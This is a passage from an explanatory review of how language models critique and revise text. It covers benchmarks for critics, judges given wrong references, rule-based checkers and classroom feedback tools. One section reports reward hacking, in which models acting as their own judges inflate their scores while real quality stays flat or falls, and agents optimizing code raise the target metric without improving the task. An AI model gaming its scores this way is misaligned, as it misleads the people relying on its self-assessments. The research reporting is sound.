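Most of these agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful, though *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found similar problems in stronger models. It tested models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files and then merging them again. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost 3 to 6% of the content on average after two edits, and about 25% after 20. These edits reorganized whole documents, so correcting a sentence should do less harm, but small losses can still add up over many rounds.

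Giving a model extra material can also make its revisions more harmful. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also saw material that Mistral had written to help.

### Scores that rise while quality does not

A revision loop needs a way to tell whether the new draft is better. The model's own score is the easiest to get, but it is unreliable. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge in five rounds of edits to 23 college application essays. People graded the same essays by the same criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better.

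A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier drafts gave scores close to the human ones. The score inflation also largely disappeared when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, and it was weaker with GPT-4. A judge that has not seen the earlier drafts therefore seems safer than one that has.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing with required concepts. Each model revised its work up to ten times and kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. In one example, GPT-4 translated a passage about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. After two small wording changes, GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, which means no errors, but a human rater's score stayed at −11.

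On 50 translations from Yoruba, GPT-4 overrated its first versions by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its tenth revisions by 14.6. The human rater found no measurable improvement. Accurate feedback from outside the model and using a larger model both reduced this overrating.

Both studies used old models, but the problem persists. In work included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly optimize code. In 74% of attempts on one set of tasks and 47% on another, the agent improved its target score without improving results on the real task.

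### Rules for revising

Acting only on the most severe complaint limits the harm a bad critic can do. When Kumar and colleagues tried this with the blind critic, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. They did not test it with an informed critic, and in that case ignoring the other complaints could leave real faults uncorrected.

It also seems reasonable to ignore complaints that don't cite evidence. Requiring citations reduced false alarms in an earlier test by Kumar and colleagues, but they did not measure its effect on revised texts. The reviser did worse when it acted only on faults that appeared in two separate reports by the informed critic, ending at 89.3% after three rounds, compared with about 92.6% without this filter. A score without reasons is not worth acting on either, since it produced a smaller gain than simply telling the model to revise (3.6 points against 5.9).

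There is some direct evidence for editing locally. When Chen and colleagues used lists of edits, the damage to content fell by almost half. Giving a model editing tools may not be enough, though. Four models in Laban and colleagues' study lost an average of 6 points more content when they could use tools, partly because they often rewrote whole files anyway. A stricter method is to have the model propose exact replacements and let a program insert them. This guarantees that the rest of the text stays the same, but a new sentence can still contradict an old one.

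Given the counts of broken requirements, it makes sense to re-test everything that had already passed, including the requirements nobody complained about. Doing so would have exposed the 146 side effects in the IFEval experiment. Kumar and colleagues did not reject revisions that scored lower than the draft, so their results don't show how much rejecting them would have helped.

Keeping the earlier version makes it possible to reject a bad revision. If a reliable program scores both versions and restores the old one whenever the new one scores lower, the score can't fall. This protects only what the program measures, and the Xu study shows that a model's own score is a poor substitute for the program's. If no program can check the writing, a person or a new judge could compare the two versions without knowing which is the revision. This is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested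 it.

Sometimes it is best not to revise. Reitich proposes estimating the fix and break rates on sample tasks and revising only if they predict a gain. On new arithmetic problems, this rule correctly predicted that using Mistral's solutions would lower Llama 3.2's accuracy. Following the rule kept accuracy at 84.9%, whereas always using the solutions would have reduced it to 64.9%. The rule was less informative on more natural problems, where the predicted gains and losses were small.

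Several studies support stopping revision early. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that gains from self-revision leveled off after the first pass, and recommends using the remaining effort for fresh attempts or outside checks. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) had a model decide whether to keep or revise each draft, and most of the benefit came in the first round. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), gains shrank with each round while costs rose steadily, and stopping at a single threshold worked better than running a fixed number of rounds.

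*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping when the text barely changes for several rounds in a row. This saves money, but a stable text can still be wrong, and so can a text that the model has decided to stop revising. In the RefineBench tests, Lee and colleagues found that most models stopped revising after three or four turns, with many faults left.

If a draft comes back unchanged while faults remain, it is probably better to try a different reviser or ask a person than to send the same feedback again. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues found repeated drafts in 79 to 90% of failed runs, depending on the task. Among runs still failing after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after allowing for how far the draft was from its target. Deleting the earlier conversation helped two models produce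 something new, but raised their final success rates by only 5 and 11 percentage points.

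## Testing whether the critic can be trusted

Applying the break-even condition requires knowing how often the critic finds real faults, how often it flags text that has none, and whether acting on its criticism helps. Few users have this information, but researchers estimate it in three main ways.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Count how many faults on a prepared list the critic reports, and how often it complains about sound text | Real faults that are not on the list |
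| Expert critique | Compare the critic's report with one that an expert wrote or corrected | Valid complaints that the expert did not make |
| Revision | Apply the critique and measure whether the text improves | Whether the critique caused the improvement |

### Counting complaints against known faults

In the simplest test, the critic only judges whether an answer is right or wrong. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 17 models in *CRITICBENCH*, using about 3,800 answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning. The result could depend heavily on the prompt. Vicuna 13B, a small model, judged 22% of the answers wrong when asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when asked to analyze each answer first. The true figure was 51.6%. A test result therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and the critic needs to be retested if the prompt changes.

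A critic can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people rated critiques from this benchmark. They judged 32% of the critiques with a correct verdict to be poor and 78% of those with a wrong verdict to be good, so in this sample a correct verdict did not indicate a good critique.

A test also needs sound texts, because a critic that objects to everything will find every fault. *RPCBench* (2026) pairs requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise with otherwise identical requests that don't. Across 400 pairs, 11 models noticed 49.5% of the false premises and wrongly criticized 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%). The benchmark tests whether models raise problems unprompted, and a critic whose prompt asks for faults would probably object more often.

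The difficulty of the faults matters as much as their number. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models looking for altered citations in legal texts caught most of the easy errors, but only 36.5 to 60.6% of the hardest ones in one collection and 51.5 to 82.7% in another. No model had both high recall on the hard errors and a low false alarm rate.

Errors are more often subtle in good drafts than in poor ones. Lan and colleagues had people classify the errors in model-written responses, and the raters judged 48% of those in high-quality responses to be subtle, compared with 9% in low-quality ones. A critic that does well on obvious planted errors may therefore miss much of what is wrong with a polished draft.

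### Marking the place and explaining the fault

A more demanding test checks whether the critic marks the right words and correctly explains what is wrong with them. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (*LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025) gave six models three tasks: finding errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts, finding errors in translations, and finding propaganda techniques in news articles. They then checked 216 of the passages marked in the data-based texts and news articles, without knowing which model had marked them.

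They judged 49.5% of the marks and 50.5% of the explanations fully correct. The models that reason at length before answering did better, at 56.4% and 58.3%. Precision in ordinary use is likely to differ from these figures, because the researchers sampled every category of error equally, including rare ones, and half the sample was about propaganda.

Some of the mistakes would be harmless, such as putting a real error in the wrong category. Others would mislead a reviser, as when models flagged rounded numbers as misleading or wrote that the data contained no wind speeds when it did. Occasionally a model marked a passage as an error and then wrote that the passage agreed with the data.

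Paid workers who had passed a qualifying test did no better at marking errors in the texts written from data. The researchers judged 45.3% of a sample of 108 of their marks correct. Even the models' correct marks overlapped little with the workers' marks, by 24% of characters if the category had to match and 51% if it did not. If the workers' marks had served as the answer key, many of the models' correct marks would have counted as false alarms. It is therefore worth having someone who knows the subject reread a sample of the apparent false alarms before accepting any false-alarm rate.

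Combining several models seems to help. In *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) had five models list errors independently and a sixth merge the lists. They also trained a small model on the merged lists. Five experts checked the errors that these two systems and an earlier one, TigerScore, reported in the same 40 texts about basketball.

| System | Errors reported | Marked words contain an error | Explanation is correct | Both |
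|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models and a merger | 366 | 83% | 63% | 60% |
| Small trained model | 308 | 72% | 39% | 35% |
| TigerScore | 65 | 32% | 38% | 12% |

TigerScore scored low on marking mostly because of complaints that did not mark any words. The other two systems were much better at locating faults than at explaining them. A reviser that relies on the small model would usually target the right words but often make the wrong change.

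The 83% is much higher than the 49.5% in Kasner and colleagues' study, but the two are hard to compare. The basketball texts come from a 2020 dataset, and the older systems that wrote them probably left more errors to find, which makes it easier for the critic to be right.

### Comparing the critique with an expert's

An expert's critique can serve as a reference for judging other critiques. Lan and colleagues built their benchmark this way. GPT-4 Turbo first wrote critiques of responses to nine kinds of task, including translation, summarization and programming, and people corrected them. GPT-4 then scores each new critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the corrected one, which counts as an 8.

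The corrected critiques made GPT-4 Turbo's grading more reliable. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human scores when it saw the critiques and 0.47 when it did not. People's scores averaged 0.79 on the same measure. GPT-3.5's correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, so a weak judge may not be able to use an expert critique.

Comparing critiques this way also shows what kinds of mistakes a critic makes. The most common problems in the model-written critiques were missed errors and poor or missing suggestions, which a count of false alarms would not reveal.

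The main weakness is that an expert's critique is only one of many possible good ones. An editor who reads the pool summary might complain that it omits the dates but not mention the cost, so a critic that raises the cost could be right and still lose marks. The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 both helped to write the reference critiques and graded the results. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 7.84 out of 10, almost level with the human-corrected critiques, and some of that score may reflect a writing style it shares with GPT-4.

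Lan and colleagues also checked whether critiques with higher scores led to better revisions. On mathematics and programming problems, Llama 2 70B got 5.3% right using its own feedback, 12.5% using feedback from a higher-scoring model, and 42.3% using the human-corrected critiques. The 42.3% is weak evidence that the scores predict better revisions, because GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it drafted those critiques. The smaller difference between 5.3% and 12.5% is better evidence.

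### Measuring whether the revision improves

In Tang and colleagues' test, the critic reads a solution to a problem, criticizes it and writes a corrected solution. The critique gets credit only if the corrected solution has the right final answer. About half of the 2,093 solutions were right to begin with, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%.

The six models tested averaged between 55.1% and 65.6% across eight sets of problems. All of them scored above 84% on school arithmetic but below 50% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They would have scored higher on GPQA by leaving the solutions unchanged. A test that counted only correct complaints could easily have missed this failure.

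These models date from 2024, and newer ones should score higher, but the method will still have a weakness, because a model can ignore the solution it is supposed to criticize and solve the problem itself. Qwen2.5 72B Math got 67.6% of the problems right when it worked from scratch, but only 58.7% when it criticized and corrected other models' solutions, so ignoring those solutions would have raised its score. Tang and colleagues wrote their prompt to discourage this shortcut and checked for it afterwards, but a right final answer still doesn't prove that the critique led to it.

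Comparing a revision made with a critique to one made without, as Kumar and colleagues did, helps to separate the critique's effect from the reviser's. Using the same reviser throughout also helps, since a poor reviser can fail to apply a good critique.

### When a judge misses the repair

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but for most writing a person or a model has to judge whether the revision is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often gets this wrong. In their experiment with planted errors, the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than either reviser (Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3 8B). For each faulty answer, it compared the revision made with the full solution and the one made without feedback, presented in random order, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

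When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. A small error is easier to overlook when the judge compares two revisions of the same answer, because the revisions differ in many other ways.

The judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and its revision with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. This preference may be reasonable when both revisions fix the error, because the one without feedback may be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. They also repeated the experiment on real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

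| Errors | Reviser | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed version | Judge preferred the unfixed version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3 8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge did worse with the stronger reviser. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that errors Gemini 3 Flash can't find by itself are also hard for a similar model to notice when judging. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge revisions by Qwen3 8B. It chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Style may also have distracted the judge, since the revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic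 changes and fewer changes of substance.

The 34% for real conversations is less reliable than it looks. A separate call to the model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint, and a human check agreed with those judgments only weakly (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In many of the 215 cases, the version labelled as fixed may not have dealt with the complaint, or the other version may have dealt with it too.

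The kappa for planted errors was much better, at 0.81. But the 205 cases are only about a tenth of the 2,000 faulty answers, so even a low rate of mislabeling could matter a lot. If the model had wrongly put 2% of the 2,000 in this group, they would make up 40 of the 205. Judges probably do often miss a repair, but the exact rates are uncertain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried having human annotators choose between the revisions, but the answers were too long and specialized for them to track small details. It was more reliable to give the model the correct fix and ask whether the revision contained it, which produced the labels with a kappa of 0.81. Anyone testing a critic can likewise ask whether the revision fixes each specific known fault, then check separately that the rest of the text is unharmed.

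### What happens when the reference is wrong

All these tests assume that the reference is right. *Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, examines what a judge does when it isn't. The researchers tested 13 judges on questions from four collections, using this procedure:

1. Take a question and its correct answer. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan.
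2. Replace the reference with a wrong answer. In a random swap, it comes from another question with the same type of answer, so the reference might become Bing Russell, an American actor. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 suggests a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" for what Iceland is made of instead of "volcanoes".
3. Keep only replacements that conflict with what the judges believe.
4. Write one candidate sentence that gives the correct answer and another that gives the wrong one.
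5. Have the judge grade both candidates against the original reference, then against the wrong one. It should accept a candidate if it matches the reference provided and reject it otherwise.

The judges' accuracy often fell sharply. The table shows the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the wrong reference | Accepted the wrong answer that matched it | Rejected the true answer that contradicted it |
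|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy by rejecting false statements that matched the false reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B usually accepted those statements, but it also accepted most of the true ones, even though they contradicted the reference.

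The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the wrong reference was an answer the judge itself had given. Judges were also less likely to follow a wrong reference when it named a famous person, and more likely to when the question concerned facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its accuracy loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. In each of 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the reasoning relied on GPT-4o's knowledge of the world.

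The researchers conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable, but their evidence is mainly about model size. For example, Qwen2.5 32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5 7B on one collection, so a larger model is not necessarily better at following the reference. However, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection with either kind of swap, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim about stronger models.

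The results suggest that making a model larger doesn't solve the problem by itself, but at least one newer model, GPT-5, had almost overcome it. Training models to reason may be part of the explanation. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B still lost 40, so reasoning was not enough for that smaller model. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5 to show what made the difference, and newer models may behave differently.

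It is also debatable whether resisting a wrong reference is a fault. It is a fault when an examiner must apply an official answer key, when the reference is newer than the judge's training, as with the name of a recently elected leader, or when the facts belong to a fictional world. A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference in these cases will reject good answers.

Obedience to the reference can do more harm when the purpose is to repair a text. GPT-5's high score means it would usually accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy if that were the reference answer. A critic that behaved the same way would tell the reviser to remove Shere Khan. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar danger in physics marking, where corrupted solutions led models to mark correct answers much too harshly. The two studies are compatible, because a model can easily have learned who Mowgli's enemy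 is but is less likely to strongly favor one result for a particular calculation.

It therefore seems best to ask the critic separately whether the candidate differs from the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. A person can then decide which text to change. The swapped-reference study did not test asking the two questions separately. It also covers only short factual answers, so a critic of longer writing might respond differently to a faulty reference.

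### A small test to run before relying on a critic

Published results can't show how a critic will behave with a particular prompt and kind of text, but a test on a few hundred short texts can give a fair idea. It needs texts with planted faults, sound texts in different words, and the reference itself submitted as a candidate. For the pool story, the critic would have the article and the editor's summary, and the test might include these candidates:

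| Candidate | Purpose | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "The council voted to close the pool for repairs." | The reference as its own candidate | No complaint |
| "Councillors have agreed to shut the pool so that builders can repair it." | Sound paraphrase | No complaint |
| "The council voted to close the pool from March to September for repairs." | True detail that the reference omits | No complaint |
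| "The council voted to close the pool for good." | Planted contradiction | "For good" should be "for repairs" |
| "The council voted to close the library for repairs." | Planted wrong detail | "Library" should be "pool" |
| "The council voted to close the pool." | Planted omission | The reason is missing |

The easiest candidate is the reference itself. Any difference the critic reports there is a false alarm and a clear warning. Passing this test proves little, because the critic may just notice that the two texts are identical. The paraphrases test whether it can tell a change of wording from a change of meaning. The candidate with the dates tests for the mistake that the FRANK critic made.

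Someone other than the person who planted the faults should check that they are real. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues reviewed 64 of their altered answers to technical questions, 92.2% were definitely wrong. Of 32 altered pieces of creative writing, only 59.4% were, because changing a detail in a story often doesn't make it worse. The texts assumed to be sound need checking too, because a critic that finds a real fault in one deserves credit. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to flawed questions, notes that some items labeled correct in existing datasets contain contradictions or other defects.

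The test should use the same prompt as the real work, with the candidates in random order and no hint about which are faulty. A planted fault counts as found only if the critic identifies where it is and what is wrong. Otherwise, a critic that complains at length will get credit by luck. Pairing each faulty text with a sound one also allows a stricter score, as in *RPCBench*, where a pair counts as a success only if the critic catches the fault and leaves the sound version alone.

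If a reviser will act on the critiques, the reviser should revise every test text once with the critique and once with only an instruction to revise. The tester should then check whether each specific planted fault was fixed. Revisions of the sound texts should preserve their meaning.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a critic complains about 10 of 100 sound texts. Its observed false-alarm rate is 10%, but another 100 texts would probably give a somewhat different number. A standard way to estimate the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval:

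(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%.

| False alarms | Sound texts | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 3 to 30% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 6 to 17% |
| 40 | 400 | 10% | 7 to 13% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 to 4% |

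Twenty sound texts are enough to identify a critic that complains about almost everything, but not to choose between two reasonable ones. Even with 100 texts, a critic that raises 10 false alarms may be no better than one that raises 15, because the second critic's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 23%. The same formula gives the uncertainty in recall when the number of planted faults replaces the number of sound texts.

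The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. A critic tends to get ten paraphrases of one summary all right or all wrong, so 100 texts based on 10 references give a less precise estimate than 100 texts based on 100 references. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the planted faults are cruder than the ones in real drafts, a larger test will narrow the interval but won't correct for that difference.

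## Model-written and rule-based feedback compared

An ordinary program can find some faults without a language model. For example, it can count the words in a summary with very little computation, and it will get the same number every time. Anyone setting up a critic therefore has to decide which faults to leave to programs.

### What a rule can decide

Programs are reliable when a requirement comes down to counting, calculating or matching exact characters. They can check that a file has the right format, that a text is under its word limit and contains every required item, and that a column of figures adds up to its total. A simple spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary, so it misses "form" where the writer meant "from". If the candidate is a program, another program can run it on test inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

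Rules work less well when a writer can express the same thing in many ways, as some possible tests for the pool summary show:

| Requirement | Program's test | Where the test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 60 words | Count the words | Almost nowhere |
| Gives the cost | Look for "£2 million" | Fails a summary that has "£2m" |
| Gives the reason | Look for "repairs" | Fails "while builders fix the roof" but passes "The council rejected repairs and will close the pool for good" |
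| Has the right emphasis | No obvious test | A summary mostly about the cost could leave readers unaware that the pool will reopen |

A programmer can add "£2m" to the second test but can't list every way of giving a reason. Testing for a missing argument in an essay is even harder, because the argument could be worded in countless ways.

Checkers can get even simple counts wrong. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes one that counted eight sentences in a five-sentence reply because it treated full stops inside code as sentence endings. For *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use tools, a model wrote a checker for Markdown formatting. The checker required a heading, a list and emphasized words together, and people had to relax it to accept any one of them.

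### Who makes which mistakes

Rule-based checkers often err by rejecting correct answers, while language models often err by accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers that developers use in training. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

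*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of both tendencies. A strict program rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the model had put a box around it, while OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets of answers that were only partly correct.

Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers when the wording can vary more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, they wrongly rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and a trained model accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have marked some wrong answers correct, so some of the rejections could have been right.

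Program tests usually err the other way, by passing a faulty program when they don't cover its fault. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Models can also be far too lenient about requirements that a program could check exactly. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested this on 820 short texts, of which 429 broke at least one requirement in their instructions. Their system, NSVIF, uses a model to split the instruction into requirements. It writes a program to check each requirement that code can decide, such as a word count, and uses a model to judge tone and topic. A logic program combines the results.

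The team also tested a version in which the model checked every requirement itself, and an ordinary judge that gave one verdict on the whole text. All three used GPT-4.1:

| Method | Faulty texts caught | Sound texts wrongly failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 19% | 0.5% | 0.59 |
| Model checks each requirement | 81% | 12.5% | 0.84 |
| Programs check what they can, model checks the rest | 95% | 4.6% | 0.95 |

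Most of the improvement came when the system began to treat each requirement separately, before any program checked a word count. Programs then removed most of the remaining mistakes. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. Newer models may do this less, especially if they can run code.

The test also favors programs, since eight of its ten types of requirement suit checking by code. The team left out qualities such as clarity, for which a model is most useful, because people disagree about them.

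The division only works if each requirement goes to the right kind of checker. When NSVIF ran on GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, it did worse than the ordinary judge. It sorted requirements wrongly in 508 of the 820 instructions, and sometimes tested whether a text was about education by looking for the word "education".

Even with GPT-4.1, NSVIF missed 23 faulty texts because the model changed them while copying them into the checker, and the changed versions passed. The simplest fix is to send the original text directly to the checker instead of having a model copy it.

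### Cost, repeatability and proposed fixes

Model-written critiques are cheap, but rule-based checks cost even less to run. Providers charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of one. At the prices that Kumar and colleagues list, a critic that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost about $1.85 per thousand critiques with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $22.50 with Claude Opus 4.8. A word counter can process the same thousand texts on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. The main expense of a rule is the labor of writing and testing it.

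In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 small programs that score a response using features such as its length and whether it stays on topic. They kept fewer than 20 for each dataset and combined the programs' votes to choose the better of two responses. Across five datasets, the programs were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The programs were about as accurate as a mid-sized open model and 47 times as fast.

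Writing the programs cost about $7, while having GPT-4 judge 20,000 pairs cost an estimated $364. GPT-4 is an old and expensive model, so the saving would be smaller with a cheaper, newer model. The programs produce only scores, so they can't replace a critique.

Programs judge more consistently than models, but they can still be biased. When Huang, Qiu and Sala swapped the order of two equally good responses, the programs never changed their choice, while nine small models changed theirs in 40 to 94% of cases. But adding decorative formatting to one response changed the programs' choice 23% of the time, more often than for any of those models. An AI coding agent then edited the programs to stop rewarding features such as numbered lists. This reduced the rate to 14%, though the decorated response still won slightly more often than it did without the decoration.

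In a study by Lin and Crosthwaite, ChatGPT's feedback varied considerably in amount and type, even with the same prompt and the same essay (described in Hyland, 2025, *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*). Such variation makes it hard to give a whole class feedback of the same standard.

Models are clearly better at proposing fixes. A rule-based program can replace a misspelled word, correct a total, or report that a summary is 14 words too long, but it can't easily decide which words to cut. A model can suggest a cut that keeps the meaning, although it may miscount the words.

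An exact report of what is wrong can still help a model fix a text. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise nine texts that broke their instructions. It fixed all nine in fewer than five attempts when NSVIF listed the violated requirements, but had still not fixed three of them after 15 attempts when told only that the text had failed. Nine texts are too few for a precise estimate, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence that feedback is more useful when it states the problem than when it gives only a verdict.

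### The entailment graph

Between fixed rules and a full language model there is a third option. Kumar and colleagues built a critic around a small model that can't write text and only estimates whether one statement follows from another, a relation called entailment. Fixed rules organize its estimates into a graph, which is a set of items joined by links:

1. The items are the requirements of the task, the sentences of the source and the claims in the answer.
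2. The links record, for example, that a source sentence supports a claim or conflicts with it, or that a claim covers a requirement.
3. Fixed patterns of links count as faults.
4. Each reported fault comes with the items and probabilities that led to it.

In the pool story, the claim that the pool will close for good should have a conflict link to the article's sentence about reopening in September. The critic could then report the claim together with that sentence.

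This critic combines rules with a trained model. The model estimates the links and the rules decide which combinations of links are faults, so the model's mistakes carry through to the report.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had the source, found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false alarms per answer without errors, compared with 7.5 for Gemini. The graph did better on texts written from data, and Gemini did better on question answering.

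The comparison may be slightly unfair to Gemini. Kumar and colleagues ran it on each answer three times and counted every problem flagged in any run, which raises both recall and false alarms. Even so, 5.6 false alarms per sound answer are too many for a reviser to act on without further checks.

The rules clearly helped. The same small model found only 64% of the errors when it was used just to compare pairs of statements. It also gave claims with marked errors a median probability of 0.986 of following from the source, almost as high as the 0.995 it gave sound claims.

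The graph failed on summaries that reworded their source. Across 200 pairs of correct and incorrect summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the incorrect ones but also 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance.

Kumar and colleagues explain that the small model treats a paraphrase as unsupported. An answer is easy to link to a passage when it uses the same wording. But "Councillors agreed to shut the baths while builders fix the roof" shares few words with an article about closing a swimming pool for repairs. A summary may also combine several sentences, none of which supports it alone. If the small model misses the connection, the fixed rules cannot recover it.

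A small model trained specifically to check facts may do better. On 1,100 claims sampled from LLM-AggreFact, the graph's balanced accuracy was 0.621. The published figure for MiniCheck, one such model, is 0.750, although it was measured on the full collection rather than this sample. The weakness therefore seems to come more from this entailment model than from small models in general.

### What happens when students use the feedback

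Schools and universities used automatic feedback long before ChatGPT. Grammarly comments on spelling, grammar and tone, and Pigai highlights errors for Chinese learners of English. Such products combine rules with statistical language processing, and some now include generative models. They have traditionally focused more on sentences than on arguments.

Their corrections can be unreliable. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* cites a study by Bai and Hu in which 58.6% of Pigai's grammar suggestions were correct, but only 21.8% of its suggestions about collocation (which words normally go together) were correct. In a semester-long study of two students, Zhang and Hyland found that teachers commented on 16 types of error and Pigai on eight.

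*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, *Assessing Writing*, April 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of secondary school and university students writing in five European languages. The feedback improved writing by 0.36 standard deviations on average, so a typical student who received it would write better than about 64% of similar students who did not.

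Feedback from Grammarly and Pigai produced statistically significant improvements and feedback from ChatGPT did not, but the differences between types of tool were not significant. These results are compatible because the first tests compared each tool's effect with zero, while the second compared the tools' effects with one another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one tool has an estimated effect of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.69, and another has an effect of 0.30, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.79. Only the first effect is significantly above zero. But the difference between them is 0.10, with an interval from about −0.47 to 0.67, so the second tool could easily be as good or better. For the same reason, the meta-analysis is not evidence that Grammarly works better than ChatGPT.

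The evidence on ChatGPT is also old. The meta-analysis covers studies published from 2011 to the end of 2024, which left little time to test ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. One trial from that period, *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo with 459 secondary students. The meta-analysis could not have included models from 2025 or 2026, so its result for ChatGPT is weak evidence about current models.

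Surface features, such as grammar and spelling, improved by 0.31 standard deviations immediately after the feedback, but the effect on later tests was close to zero (−0.02). Deeper features, such as structure, content and coherence, also improved by 0.31 at first, and the later effect was 0.54. Students may accept a spelling correction without learning the rule, whereas reorganizing an argument makes them think about how to write one. But the later figures may come from a different group of studies, so they don't show that the same students kept improving.

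Hyland asks whether automatic feedback produces better writers or only better texts. A teacher wants better writers, so a correction that students accept and forget has limited value. But when a model revises a single text, the same correction is useful if it is right.

The results on deeper features also don't show that models judge arguments well. Hyland doubts that ChatGPT can give reliable feedback on how students argue, because the essays it writes contain fewer expressions of doubt and personal opinion than students' essays do. This evidence is indirect, since a model might recognize good features that it rarely uses. Models are useful here mainly because rules can do so little to judge arguments.

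### Dividing the work

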